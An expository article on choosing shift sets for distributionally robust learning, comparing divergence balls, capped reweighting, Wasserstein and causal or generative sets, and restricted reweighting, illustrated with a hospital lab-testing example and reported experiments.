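# Specifying Distribution Shifts for Robust Learning by Mechanism Changes or by Reweighting

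## What a set of distribution shifts is

People train a predictive model on data from one place and period, then use it in other places and at later times. Statisticians call the difference between the training data and the data the model encounters later a distribution shift, or dataset shift. Standard training methods assume there is no shift. Robust learning protects a model against a set of distributions it may encounter after training. Researchers disagree about how to choose this set, called the shift set.

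*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a model that diagnoses a disease from patient records and relies heavily on one laboratory test result. The model could be unsafe at a hospital where doctors seldom order that test, even if the patients and the disease are the same. Cross-validation would not detect this problem, because it tests the model on held-back records from the original hospital. Data from many other hospitals would help, but they are expensive to gather and may still not differ in how often doctors order the test.

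### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let X stand for the inputs, Y for the outcome, f for the model, θ for its adjustable parameters and ℓ for the loss, a number that is high when a prediction is bad. The training distribution P is the distribution that produced the available data. Ordinary training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss under P:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\right]$$

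The robust objective replaces P with the least favourable member of a shift set 𝒮:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\right]$$

The inner part (sup, the largest value or the limit that the values approach) is the worst-case loss of a given model. The outer part searches for the model with the smallest worst-case loss. This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) traces it back to Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who does not know the distribution of demand. The shift set is also called an ambiguity set, uncertainty set or robustness set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines it as a family of probability distributions on a common space, without restricting how the family is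 described. If P is the only member of the family, the robust objective is the ordinary training objective.

The inner part is useful on its own. A regulator, or a hospital that buys a finished model, cannot retrain it but can estimate how badly it might perform. Subbaswamy and colleagues work on this evaluation problem. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) also addresses it, with a method that needs only the loss on each data point, not access to the model. An evaluation gives a worst-case loss and sometimes a description of the distribution that produces it. Training is harder because the worst distribution changes with the model's parameters, and a set that works well for evaluation may be of little use for training. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the shifts in the set. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case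 loss will be too optimistic if the specified shifts miss important real changes.

### The laboratory-testing example

Thams and colleagues reduce the hospital case to three variables. A patient is ill (Y = 1) with probability 0.5. Doctors order a test (O = 1) for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of ill ones. A tested patient's lab result L is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.5 for the ill and −0.5 for the healthy. An untested patient's record holds the dummy value L = 0. The model predicts Y from O and L, using a logistic regression on L for tested patients and, for untested patients, the proportion of them who were ill in the training data.

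A test order is informative because doctors test people who look ill. Half of all patients are ill, but the rate is 73% among tested patients and 27% among untested ones. A rule based only on the order, O, would therefore be right for 73% of patients. The laboratory value, L, adds little because its bell curves for ill and healthy patients overlap. Thams and colleagues put the full model's accuracy at 75%. In effect, the model classifies every untested patient as healthy and every tested patient as ill unless L is below about −1. Most of its accuracy therefore depends on doctors' testing habits, which a hospital can easily change.

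### Weights and support

Suppose that the hospital becomes more sparing and its doctors now test only half of the ill patients, while everything else stays as it was. The four kinds of patient then occur in new proportions:

| Patients | Share before | Share after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 0.365 | 0.365 | 1 |
| Healthy, tested | 0.135 | 0.135 | 1 |
| Ill, untested | 0.135 | 0.25 | 1.85 |
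| Ill, tested | 0.365 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The weight, or density ratio, is how much more or less likely a data point is under the shifted distribution than under the training distribution. Its use lies in the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{P}[w\,\ell], \qquad w = Q/P,$$

by which an analyst can estimate the loss at the changed hospital from the old records, counting each untested ill patient 1.85 times and each tested ill patient 0.68 times. In this case accuracy drops from 75% to about 64%. Weights always average 1 under the training distribution, so a shift that makes some patients more common must make others rarer.

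Reweighting can reduce a value's probability to zero, but it cannot raise a probability that is already zero. A reweighted distribution therefore stays within the support of the training distribution, which is the set of values that can occur under it. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that records from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will do in an intensive care unit, because some events happen only in intensive care. The same limit applies to any shift set that consists of reweightings. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, consider it a serious drawback of sets based on φ-divergences, a class of distances that compare two distributions through their weights. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved and how far, can include distributions outside the training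 support.

The limit is more severe when the set is built around the finite sample instead of the distribution behind it, because reweighting can only give weight to values of L already in the sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that if the true distribution is continuous, a set built around the sample with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best-known φ-divergence, contains the true distribution with probability zero.

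### Factorisation and mechanisms

The table above altered the testing of ill patients and left the rest alone. What makes this possible is that any joint distribution splits into a product of conditional distributions, here

$$P(Y,O,L) = P(Y)\,P(O\mid Y)\,P(L\mid O,Y).$$

The change replaced the middle factor and kept the other two, so the weights depend on O and Y but not on L. Subbaswamy and colleagues use a general form of this idea. They divide the variables into a group Z whose distribution must stay fixed, a group W whose distribution given Z may change, and the remaining variables V. They then factor the joint distribution as P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z), where only the middle factor can change.

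A conditional distribution is a mechanism when it describes a variable given its direct causes. P(O | Y) qualifies in the example, where illness leads doctors to order tests. But the joint distribution can also be split in other ways, such as P(O) P(Y | O) P(L | O, Y), where P(Y | O) is not a mechanism because ordering a test doesn't make anyone ill. If the testing rate P(O = 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in this second split and the other factors stay the same, the share of ill patients rises from 50% to about 64%, as if testing caused disease. Thams and colleagues make the same point with a version of the example that includes age, where the wrong split turns a change in testing into a change in how old the patients are. Their method can still compute the loss under such a shift, but the shift doesn't plausibly describe anything a hospital might do.

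Missing variables cause a subtler failure. If doctors order the test when they notice an unrecorded symptom that signals the illness, giving more weight to tested patients increases the share of people with the symptom, while a real policy of wider testing would mostly reach people without it. Subbaswamy and colleagues state informally that Z must contain enough variables to adjust for confounding (common causes, such as the symptom) between W and the variables it affects. When it does, changing P(W | Z) has the same effect as a real intervention on how W comes about.

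### Covariate shift and outcome shift

An older vocabulary classifies shifts by inputs and outcome, without reference to causes. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs X that leaves the relation of outcome to inputs, P(Y | X), unchanged. It is a reweighting that depends only on X. *TAFFY* (2026), which generates artificial shifts for a model of tabular data, multiplies the original distribution by a factor b(x) and rescales so that the total is 1. This keeps P(Y | X) the same wherever the shifted inputs can occur. Outcome shift (also called concept shift or Y|X shift) is a change in P(Y | X).

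Both kinds of shift can occur together. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies an American online retailer that built a model to predict which new customers would stop buying. The model was trained on customers who joined before the firm launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion and applied to customers who joined afterwards. The later customers had a different profile, which is covariate shift. One important feature also changed its relationship to the outcome, as large emailed discounts went with a higher risk of leaving before the promotion but a lower risk after it. A neural network's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, fell from 0.729 to 0.676, and a tree-based model's fell by about as much.

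The remedy depends on the kind of shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses census data and a model that predicts employment to separate covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. It then uses the result to choose among repairs such as reweighting the existing data, finding a missing input, or paying for new data from the target population. Reweighting by inputs is a natural repair for covariate shift, but a model cannot learn a relation that is absent from the old data, however they are weighted.

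This vocabulary corresponds poorly to mechanisms, as the sparing hospital shows. Only one mechanism changed there, but the inputs changed, with the share of patients with a test falling from 50% to 38.5%, and so did the outcome given inputs, with the share of ill people among the untested rising from 27% to 41%. This happens because the outcome is a cause of one of the inputs. If the model also used age, a change in the age of patients would be pure covariate shift. Assuming that P(Y | X) is fixed therefore rules out the testing problem, as Thams and colleagues note.

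Outcome shift is also difficult to define. Comparing P(Y | X = x) before and after the shift requires values of x that occur both times, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) argues that this requirement may fail when the inputs shift as well. It instead pairs old inputs with new ones using an optimal transport plan, which moves one input distribution onto the other with little total movement, and compares outcomes across the pairs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the same approach.

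### Three demands on a shift set

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn write that a good set should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, small enough to exclude pathological distributions, and of a form that standard optimisation software can handle. Their "true distribution" is the one that generated the sample, so statistical theory gives the set size needed for a given number of data points. But records from one hospital, however many there are, cannot show how far a future hospital will differ. To meet the first requirement in that case, the set should contain the shifts that actually happen, and deciding which those are requires a judgement about the world.

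The first two demands conflict because a larger set can only raise the worst-case loss. In the example, the set of all possible testing policies surely contains whatever the next hospital does, but it also contains the policy of testing every healthy patient and no ill one. Thams and colleagues find that the model's accuracy falls to 16% under that policy, which is little guide to its accuracy at any real hospital. Training against the same set is no more useful, because the set includes a hospital that tests nobody. No model can beat a coin toss there, so the best achievable worst-case accuracy is 50%. A rule that tosses a coin for everyone reaches this accuracy, as does a rule that tosses a coin only for untested patients and uses the sign of L for the rest. The robust objective ranks the two rules equally, even though the second is right for 69% of tested patients.

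But shrinking the set narrows the guarantee. If the set lets the testing rate for ill patients range only from 0.6 to 0.8, the guarantee does not cover the sparing hospital, whose rate is 0.5. Duan and colleagues compare the choice to an insurance premium, where some performance is given up in normal times for protection in bad ones, and call the design of practically meaningful sets an open challenge. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that DRO trades performance against a measure of robustness, and that the choice of set determines the measure, so the set's size is not all that matters. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) observes that a Wasserstein ball large enough to hold the true distribution may also hold many irrelevant ones, which prior knowledge can help remove.

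Computation is a third consideration in choosing the set. Wen and Yang describe a "fundamental tension between expressiveness and tractability": sets confined to the training support are often easy to optimise over but miss shifts that bring new values, while sets without that restriction require a search over an infinite-dimensional space. Domain knowledge does not necessarily make the problem easier, since a set that a doctor would call realistic may have a mathematical form that is hard to work with.

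Researchers make different compromises when defining this set. Some include every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Others allow reweighting only of chosen variables, groups or conditional distributions, and hold the rest fixed. Thams and colleagues specify which mechanisms may change and describe each change with a few numbers, δ, where δ = 0 means no change. Other causal work also specifies the mechanisms, but lets them change without limit and looks for predictors that perform well however those mechanisms change.

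## The case for allowing every distribution near the training data

The least demanding way to build a shift set is to choose a distance between distributions and a radius, then protect the model against every distribution within that radius of the training distribution P. This method requires no account of how the data arose or which changes to expect. Supporters regard that as a strength, since a hospital, for example, rarely knows which of its practices will change next. Critics reply that many distributions in this ball around P could never occur, and that for classifiers the extra protection may bring no benefit.

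### Balls of reweighted distributions

The φ-divergences of the previous section, which many papers call f-divergences, take a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and average it over the weights:

$$D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi(w)],\qquad w=Q/P.$$

The divergence is zero when every weight is 1 and grows as the weights spread out. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(w) = w log w. The Pearson divergence uses φ(w) = (w − 1)², which makes it the variance of the weights. A ball of radius ρ contains every distribution whose weights satisfy

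$$w\ge 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_P[w]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi(w)]\le\rho.$$

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe training against this ball as a game between an adversary, who picks the weights, and a learner, who picks the parameters. The conditions don't link the weights of similar patients, so this is free reweighting. The distribution at the sparing hospital, where doctors test only half of the ill patients, has a KL divergence of about 0.06 from the original hospital's. A KL ball of that radius around the original distribution contains it, along with every other reweighting that is equally close.

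The loss under Q exceeds the loss under P by the covariance of the weights and the losses, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. For the Pearson ball, the worst-case loss is therefore at most the mean loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss, with equality when ρ is small enough that no weight has to go below zero. Training against the ball thus penalises a model whose losses are uneven.

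A simpler set only caps the weights:

$$0\le w\le 1/q,\qquad \mathbb{E}_P[w]=1.$$

This set is also an f-divergence ball, with φ equal to zero up to 1/q and infinite beyond it. A distribution Q belongs to the set exactly when P = qQ + (1 − q)R for some distribution R, so that Q describes a subpopulation making up a share q of the training distribution and R describes everyone else. Larger subpopulations also belong, because their weights are smaller. The largest weight at the sparing hospital is 1.85, so its distribution is in the set when q is 0.54 or less.

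### The worst-case loss is the mean of the worst fraction

The capped set seems to require a search over every possible subpopulation, but the search reduces to finding one number. Take any threshold η. Because the weights average 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)]\le\eta+\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big],$$

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The inequality holds because a weight is at most 1/q where the loss exceeds η, and at least 0 where the loss falls short of it. Every choice of η gives such an upper bound, and the smallest of these bounds is attainable. The adversary sets η to the loss that a share q of the data exceeds, gives those points the weight 1/q and gives all others the weight 0. (If several points tie at η, they receive whatever weight brings the average to 1.) Hence

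$$\sup_{0\le w\le 1/q,\;\mathbb{E}_P[w]=1}\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the dual of the original problem, and its value is the mean loss over the fraction q of the data with the highest loss. Financial analysts call this the conditional value-at-risk.

Suppose ten records have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and q = 0.2. The mean loss is 1.2 over all ten records and 4 over the worst two. With a threshold of η = 2, the excess losses are 1 and 3, their average over all ten records is 0.4, and the formula gives 2 + 0.4/0.2 = 4. Thresholds of 0 and 5 give looser bounds of 6 and 5.

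Robust training can stay as manageable as ordinary training when the loss is convex in the parameters θ, as it is for linear and logistic regression. The robust objective is then convex too, so any minimum that a descent method finds is the best one. This holds because the weighted loss for fixed weights is a sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients, which is convex, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. The argument applies to every f-divergence ball. For the capped set, the excess loss in the dual is convex in θ and η together, so an analyst can replace the game with a single minimisation that has one extra variable. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because their losses are not convex in θ.

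### Reasons to leave the shift unnamed

John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong, who developed much of the theory of this approach, want a model that performs well across the whole population, including parts that nobody has identified. Suppose a hospital's model does badly for patients who speak little of the local language. These patients make up 15% of the total, and the records have no column for language. An auditor cannot compute the group's mean loss, but the capped set with q = 0.15 contains the group's distribution, so that loss is at most the mean loss of the worst 15% of records. The same limit holds for every other group of at least that size, whether or not the variable that defines it appears in the data. Hu and colleagues mention a 2018 application of this kind, in which Hashimoto and co-workers used an f-divergence ball to seek fairness without demographic information.

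An analyst who uses a ball also does not need a causal graph. The analyst never splits the joint distribution into factors, and so cannot choose a wrong split like the one in the laboratory-testing example. No one has to predict which mechanism will change or agree on which groups deserve protection.

Finally, a single number, q, sets the size of the set of allowed distributions. A buyer can compare two models at the same q, or plot each model's worst-case loss against q to see how small a subpopulation must be before the loss becomes unacceptable.

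The same mathematics serves a different purpose when the radius shrinks as data accumulate. Hu and colleagues point out that Duchi, Namkoong and their co-authors used shrinking balls in several papers to guard against sampling error, assuming that later data come from the same distribution. A ball meant to cover a real shift must not shrink as the hospital collects more records.

### When the loss counts only errors

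The case for free reweighting weakens when the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. If a classifier has an error rate e, the worst fraction q of the data consists of its errors, topped up with correct cases if there are too few errors to fill it. The worst-case error rate is therefore e/q, or 1 if e is larger than q:

| Ordinary error rate | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
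| 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

For a given q, the worst-case error rate depends on how many points a classifier gets wrong, not on which ones. One classifier may spread its 10% of errors evenly over all patients, while another misclassifies only the patients at one small clinic, and all of them. At q = 0.2 both have a worst-case error rate of 50%, although only the second would fail if the clinic's patients became more common. The rates are equal because the set contains every subpopulation, including the patients each classifier gets wrong. The hospital model from the previous section, which has an error rate of 25%, has a worst-case error rate of about 46% at q = 0.54, compared with the 36% it would have at the sparing hospital.

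Hu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any f-divergence ball. Because φ is convex, the adversary can reach the worst case by giving all wrong points one common weight and all right points another, so the worst-case error rate depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate. In the KL ball of radius 0.5 that they use in their experiments, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 10% has a worst-case error rate of about 50%. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error rate gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate, except that all classifiers whose worst-case error rate reaches 100% tie. The result holds for samples as well as for the underlying distribution, and for any type of model. Minimizing the worst-case error rate therefore selects the classifier with the fewest ordinary errors.

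### Training with a substitute loss

Analysts rarely train on error counts, because these change in jumps and so leave descent methods no slope to follow. They use a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, which falls as the model's score for the correct class rises. A good substitute is calibrated, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions yields the Bayes classifier. This classifier predicts the more likely class for every input, so it makes the fewest errors under P.

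Hu and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, robust training with such a substitute does not produce a different classifier. They assume that φ is differentiable, that the model can be any measurable function, that the learner knows the true distribution, and that the substitute loss is calibrated and treats the classes symmetrically. Every solution of robust training then agrees with the Bayes classifier on almost all inputs that receive weight under the worst distribution, and at least one solution agrees with it on almost all inputs under P.

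The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that 70% of the patients with the same record are ill, but the robust model classifies them as healthy. With a calibrated loss, this can be the best choice only if the adversary's weights have made the healthy patients the majority, so the healthy must have larger weights than the ill. But the model has a higher loss on the ill patients, so the adversary could raise the loss by moving some weight from the healthy to the ill. The new weights would still be inside the ball because they would be more even. This contradicts the assumption that the adversary had already chosen the worst weights.

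Hu and colleagues also give a result for finite samples that covers any model with a single numerical output, including a neural network. If the loss is differentiable, every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, whose slope is the original slope multiplied by a factor that grows with the loss. For example, the dual for capped weights turns robust training into ordinary training on (ℓ − η)₊/q, so losses below the threshold η stop counting and the slope of every loss above it is multiplied by 1/q. If the original loss is convex and calibrated, and a score of zero still receives positive weight, as it always does for the KL ball, then the steeper loss is also convex and calibrated. Robust training then has the same target classifier as ordinary training but is more sensitive to outliers.

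Hu and colleagues' 2018 experiments fit this account. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL ball of radius 0.5 and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Free reweighting raised the ordinary error rate on all eight, by between 0.1 percentage points on census data (15.3% to 15.4%) and 5.6 points on satellite images (25.2% to 30.8%). They also measured the error under the worst change in class proportions, where free reweighting beat ordinary training on only two of the eight datasets. Free reweighting did achieve the lowest worst-case substitute loss of the methods they compared, as it was designed to, but this success did not carry over to errors.

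### Replies to the pessimistic results

Much of this criticism does not apply to regression, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because analysts usually train and judge a regression model with the same loss. Suppose one model has a squared error of 1 for everyone, while another has an error of 0 for 90% of people and 10 for the rest. Both have a mean error of 1, but the worst fifth averages 1 for the first model and 5 for the second, so training against the capped set favours the first. The same is true of a hospital that uses a classifier's predicted probabilities and cares about how wrong they are, since the results above concern only which class the model predicts.

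Outliers remain a problem. If 99 records have a loss of 1 and one faulty record has a loss of 50, the faulty record makes up a hundredth of the data but a fifth of the 5% of records with the highest loss. Hu and colleagues advise analysts to take extra care that no outliers are present before they apply this training to regression. No general rule can separate a faulty record from a member of a small, neglected group, because both have a high loss.

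Another reply is that the agreement with the Bayes classifier requires a model that can represent any function, and so can improve its predictions for one kind of patient without worsening them for others. A linear model has to compromise, and a steeper loss can lead to a different compromise, perhaps one that suits a minority better. This reply only partly supports robust training, because the ranking result applies to limited models too. The new compromise therefore cannot have a lower worst-case error rate over the ball than the classifier with the fewest errors, and any benefit has to appear on particular shifts that the user cares about.

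More recent results suggest that such benefits occur. Wen and Yang trained a network with eight hidden units on 4,096 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, then tested it on clean and corrupted digits from MNIST and from a United States Postal Service collection. Training with a KL ball raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 65.3%, and accuracy on clean MNIST digits also rose slightly. This counts against the view that free reweighting is useless for classification. It is consistent with the theorems, because so small a network is far from able to represent every function.

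Hu and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their theorems and tie the weights together by latent classes, which restricts the adversary.

### Balls of moved points

Wasserstein balls escape the support limit, because the adversary moves points instead of reweighting them. A transport plan π pairs each old point x with a new point x′, so that the old points follow P and the new ones follow Q. Given a cost c(x, x′) for moving a point, the Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

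$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(x,x')\big],$$

and the ball contains every Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

Suppose the hospital buys a new analyser that reads 0.3 higher on every sample. Half of the patients have a test, so the lab value changes by 0.15 on average, and a Wasserstein ball of that radius contains the shift if distance is measured by the change in lab value. The capped set does not contain the shift for any q, because the bell curves have no upper limit and, far enough into the upper tail, the shifted curve is more than 1/q times as high as the old one. A KL ball of radius about 0.02 would contain the shift, but only if it is centred on the full distribution rather than a finite sample.

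The worst-case loss over this ball depends on how sensitive the model is to small changes in its inputs. If moving a point by one unit of cost changes the loss by at most K, the worst-case loss is at most the mean loss plus Kρ. A Wasserstein ball penalises this sensitivity, whereas a Pearson ball penalises uneven losses. For this reason, Hu and colleagues associate Wasserstein balls with protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model.

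The cost function weakens the claim that a single size parameter is enough. To reach the hospital that tests sparingly, 11.5% of all patients must switch from tested to untested, and the analyst has to decide how many units of lab value one switch equals. A large value excludes changes in testing from the ball, while a small one includes hospitals with very different testing habits. An f-divergence doesn't require this decision because it ignores how similar two points are.

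A plain Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that make no sense, such as ones in which untested patients have a lab result of 0.3 instead of the dummy value 0. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) argue in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* that including such distributions makes a model too conservative whenever the data have a temporal or causal structure. Two recent proposals try to remove them.

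### Moving the noise and keeping the equations

Ehyaei and colleagues start from a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. They use a small model of age A and education E, both on a standardised scale:

$$A=U_A,\qquad E=\alpha A+U_E.$$

The noise terms U_A and U_E are independent, and α measures how strongly age affects education. The method assumes no hidden common causes and that an analyst can recover the noise from the data, here by subtracting αA from E. It then moves each noise term separately, keeps the terms independent, and passes the new noise through the original equations. A plain Wasserstein ball can pair any age with any level of education if the move is small enough. In the structural set, age and education may each become more or less varied, but education still depends on age in the same way.

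An intermediate set preserves the causal graph but not the equations, so α may change. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, for a given radius, the structural set lies inside the graph-preserving set, which lies inside the plain ball. They offer a relaxed version that penalises plans for departing from the structure. With no penalty, this version is the plain ball, and it approaches the structural set as the penalty grows.

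Their experiment measures how much the worst-case value of a function falls when the set preserves the equations as well as the graph. They simulated the age and education model with values of α between −1 and 1, drew 10,000 distributions from each set, and recorded the highest average value of each of several test functions. For the squared difference between age and education, the worst case was higher when the set preserved only the graph, by 5.5% at a radius of 0.1 and 29.6% at a radius of 0.4. For the square of their sum, the gaps were 1.1% and 1.9%. The benefit of preserving the equations therefore depends heavily on the loss.

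This evidence is limited because Ehyaei and colleagues trained no predictor and compared the structural set with the plain ball only by plotting the two. The percentages are also rough, since a search through 10,000 random members may miss the worst one. Ehyaei and colleagues say they still need a strong duality theorem, which would turn robust training with this set into an easier problem.

More seriously, the repair gives up what made the ball attractive, since the analyst now also needs a causal graph and the equations, or good estimates of them. The structural set also excludes any change to the equations. If an expansion of universities made younger people better educated relative to their elders, α would change, and the noise computed with the old α would depend on age. The structural set does not contain this shift at any radius, but the graph-preserving set does if its radius is large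 enough. Whether a change in α is unrealistic or exactly what the analyst should guard against depends on the application.

### Letting a generative model mark the boundary

The second proposal uses a generative model, a network that learns to produce new data resembling its training data, in place of causal knowledge. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) builds a shift set from diffusion models, which turn random noise into data in many small steps. Their 2026 paper extends the method to other generators, including variational autoencoders, which compress each data point into a short code and reconstruct it. The shift set contains the output distribution of every version of the generator whose reconstruction loss on the training data stays within a set limit.

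Wen and Yang prove that a low reconstruction loss limits the KL divergence from the training distribution P to the generator's distribution. This divergence is infinite if the generator cannot produce a value that is possible under P, so distributions in the generative set may add new values but must keep all the old ones. The usual KL ball limits the divergence in the opposite direction, which excludes any shifted distribution that produces values impossible under P.

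Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the generator's parameters to raise the predictor's loss on generated data, while a penalty grows whenever the reconstruction loss exceeds the budget. The second generates a dataset and trains the predictor on it.

In the main experiment, Wen and Yang forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, which is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. They trained on 438 sequences from California for 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 other sets of 312 sequences each, from California in earlier years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. Every method used the same type of forecasting network.

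| Training method | Mean squared error, average of 14 test sets | Mean squared error, worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball, approximate | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary, with data from a diffusion model added | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL ball, with a diffusion model as adversary | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Wasserstein ball around an autoencoder's codes | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
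| Generative set, autoencoder | 0.0168 | 0.0463 |
| Generative set, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The KL ball cut the average error by more than a third compared with ordinary training, which supports the reply that free reweighting suits regression. But adding generated data without a worst-case search did slightly better, so part of the generative set's advantage comes from the extra data. The search accounts for the fall in error from 0.0271 to 0.0163. The choice of set also matters, since the same type of diffusion model reduced the error only to 0.0259 when it had to stay within a KL ball.

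On the digit images, the autoencoder version of the generative set reached an average accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 67.1% for the approximate Wasserstein ball and 65.3% for the KL ball. On clean MNIST digits, however, the KL ball did better, with 86.9% against 85.3%. Training with the generative set also takes longer. In the electricity experiment it took about 32 minutes with a diffusion model and 8 minutes with an autoencoder, compared with two and a half minutes for the KL ball.

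There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. The Wasserstein baseline relaxes the original problem, and Wen and Yang consider such relaxations too conservative, so its score is weak evidence of how an exact Wasserstein ball would perform. The 2025 paper reports the same electricity figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The results also depend on the budget, which Wen and Yang chose for the best average performance on validation data. With a smaller budget, the generator stayed too close to the Californian data, and with a larger one, the predictor trained against irrelevant distributions.

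The set can contain only distributions that the generator can produce. Wen and Yang show that the further the real test distributions are from the nearest ones the generator can produce, the larger the gap between the worst distribution the method finds and the true worst one. Their narrower diffusion models did worse, and halving the network's width raised the error on the worst test set from 0.0509 to 0.0608. Even with the full-sized version, the error was about ten times as high in Queensland in 2023 as in California in 2022. None of the forecasting models had trained on data from Queensland, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that error a better shift set could remove.

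## The case for reweighting only chosen parts of the distribution

Restricted reweighting keeps the open-ended weights of the previous section but lets only part of the distribution change. The analyst specifies that part by choosing some variables or groups, written U here, and all records with the same value of U must receive the same weight. The analyst does not have to write a formula for how the weights depend on U.

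Tying the weights together changes the worst case because

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w(U)\,\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(U)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid U]\big].$$

Only the average loss at each value of U matters, so the adversary can no longer put extra weight on individual errors. The two classifiers in the previous section both had a worst-case error rate of 50% under free reweighting with q = 0.2. If the weights may depend only on the clinic, the rate falls to 10% for the classifier whose errors are spread evenly across clinics and stays at 50% for the one that fails at a single clinic.

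Researchers have proposed four main versions:

| What may move | What stays fixed | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of the inputs, P(X) | P(Y given X) | The smallest share q to protect |
| The proportions of known groups | The distribution within each group | A group label for every training record |
| The proportions of latent classes, within a radius | The distribution within each class | A class for every training record, and the radius |
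| One conditional distribution, P(W given Z) | P(Z), and the distribution of everything else given W and Z | The variables Z and W, and the share q |

### Reweighting the inputs

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, let the distribution of the inputs move and hold P(Y | X) fixed. Their set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share q of the data, provided that X alone determines how likely a record is to belong to it. The worst-fraction formula still applies, but to the expected loss given X instead of the loss itself:

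$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid X]-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

This value is never higher than the one for free reweighting, and the two agree when X determines Y exactly.

An example from the paper shows how much free reweighting can differ from reweighting that depends only on x. For 85% of the data, x lies between 0 and 1, and y equals x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the other 15%, x lies between −1 and 0, and y equals |x| exactly. A line through the origin with slope 1 fits the majority well. Its mean absolute error is about 0.8 on the majority, all due to noise, and 1 on the minority. But about three-quarters of the largest 15% of errors come from the majority, because noise makes some of its errors very large. With q = 0.15, the worst-case loss under free reweighting is about 1.9, far above the mean loss of either group. When the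 weights depend only on x, the noise averages out. The worst-case loss is then about 1.2, and most of the worst subpopulation comes from the minority.

Nobody observes the expected loss given X. If several people label the same item, as often happens with text and images, an analyst can average the losses over the labels, but a patient has only one outcome. Duchi and colleagues instead assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with x, so similar records provide information about one another. Their method can move some of the loss from one record to another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and then penalises any loss that still exceeds the threshold η. The analyst has to choose how steeply the expected loss may change. The method becomes free reweighting if the analyst sets no limit, because no smoothing takes place, and ordinary training if the analyst allows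 no change at all.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs d grows. In the version Duchi and colleagues favour, the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)) for n records, so with ten inputs, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data. They suspect the bound is too pessimistic, and their 2020 simulations support this. With 50 inputs, their method did worse than free reweighting only with as few as 100 records, and it beat both free reweighting and ordinary training with more than 1,000. These simulations added inputs to the example above, which suits the method well, but Duchi and colleagues also report that the method typically improved results for unseen subpopulations in real data on word similarity, wine quality and reoffending.

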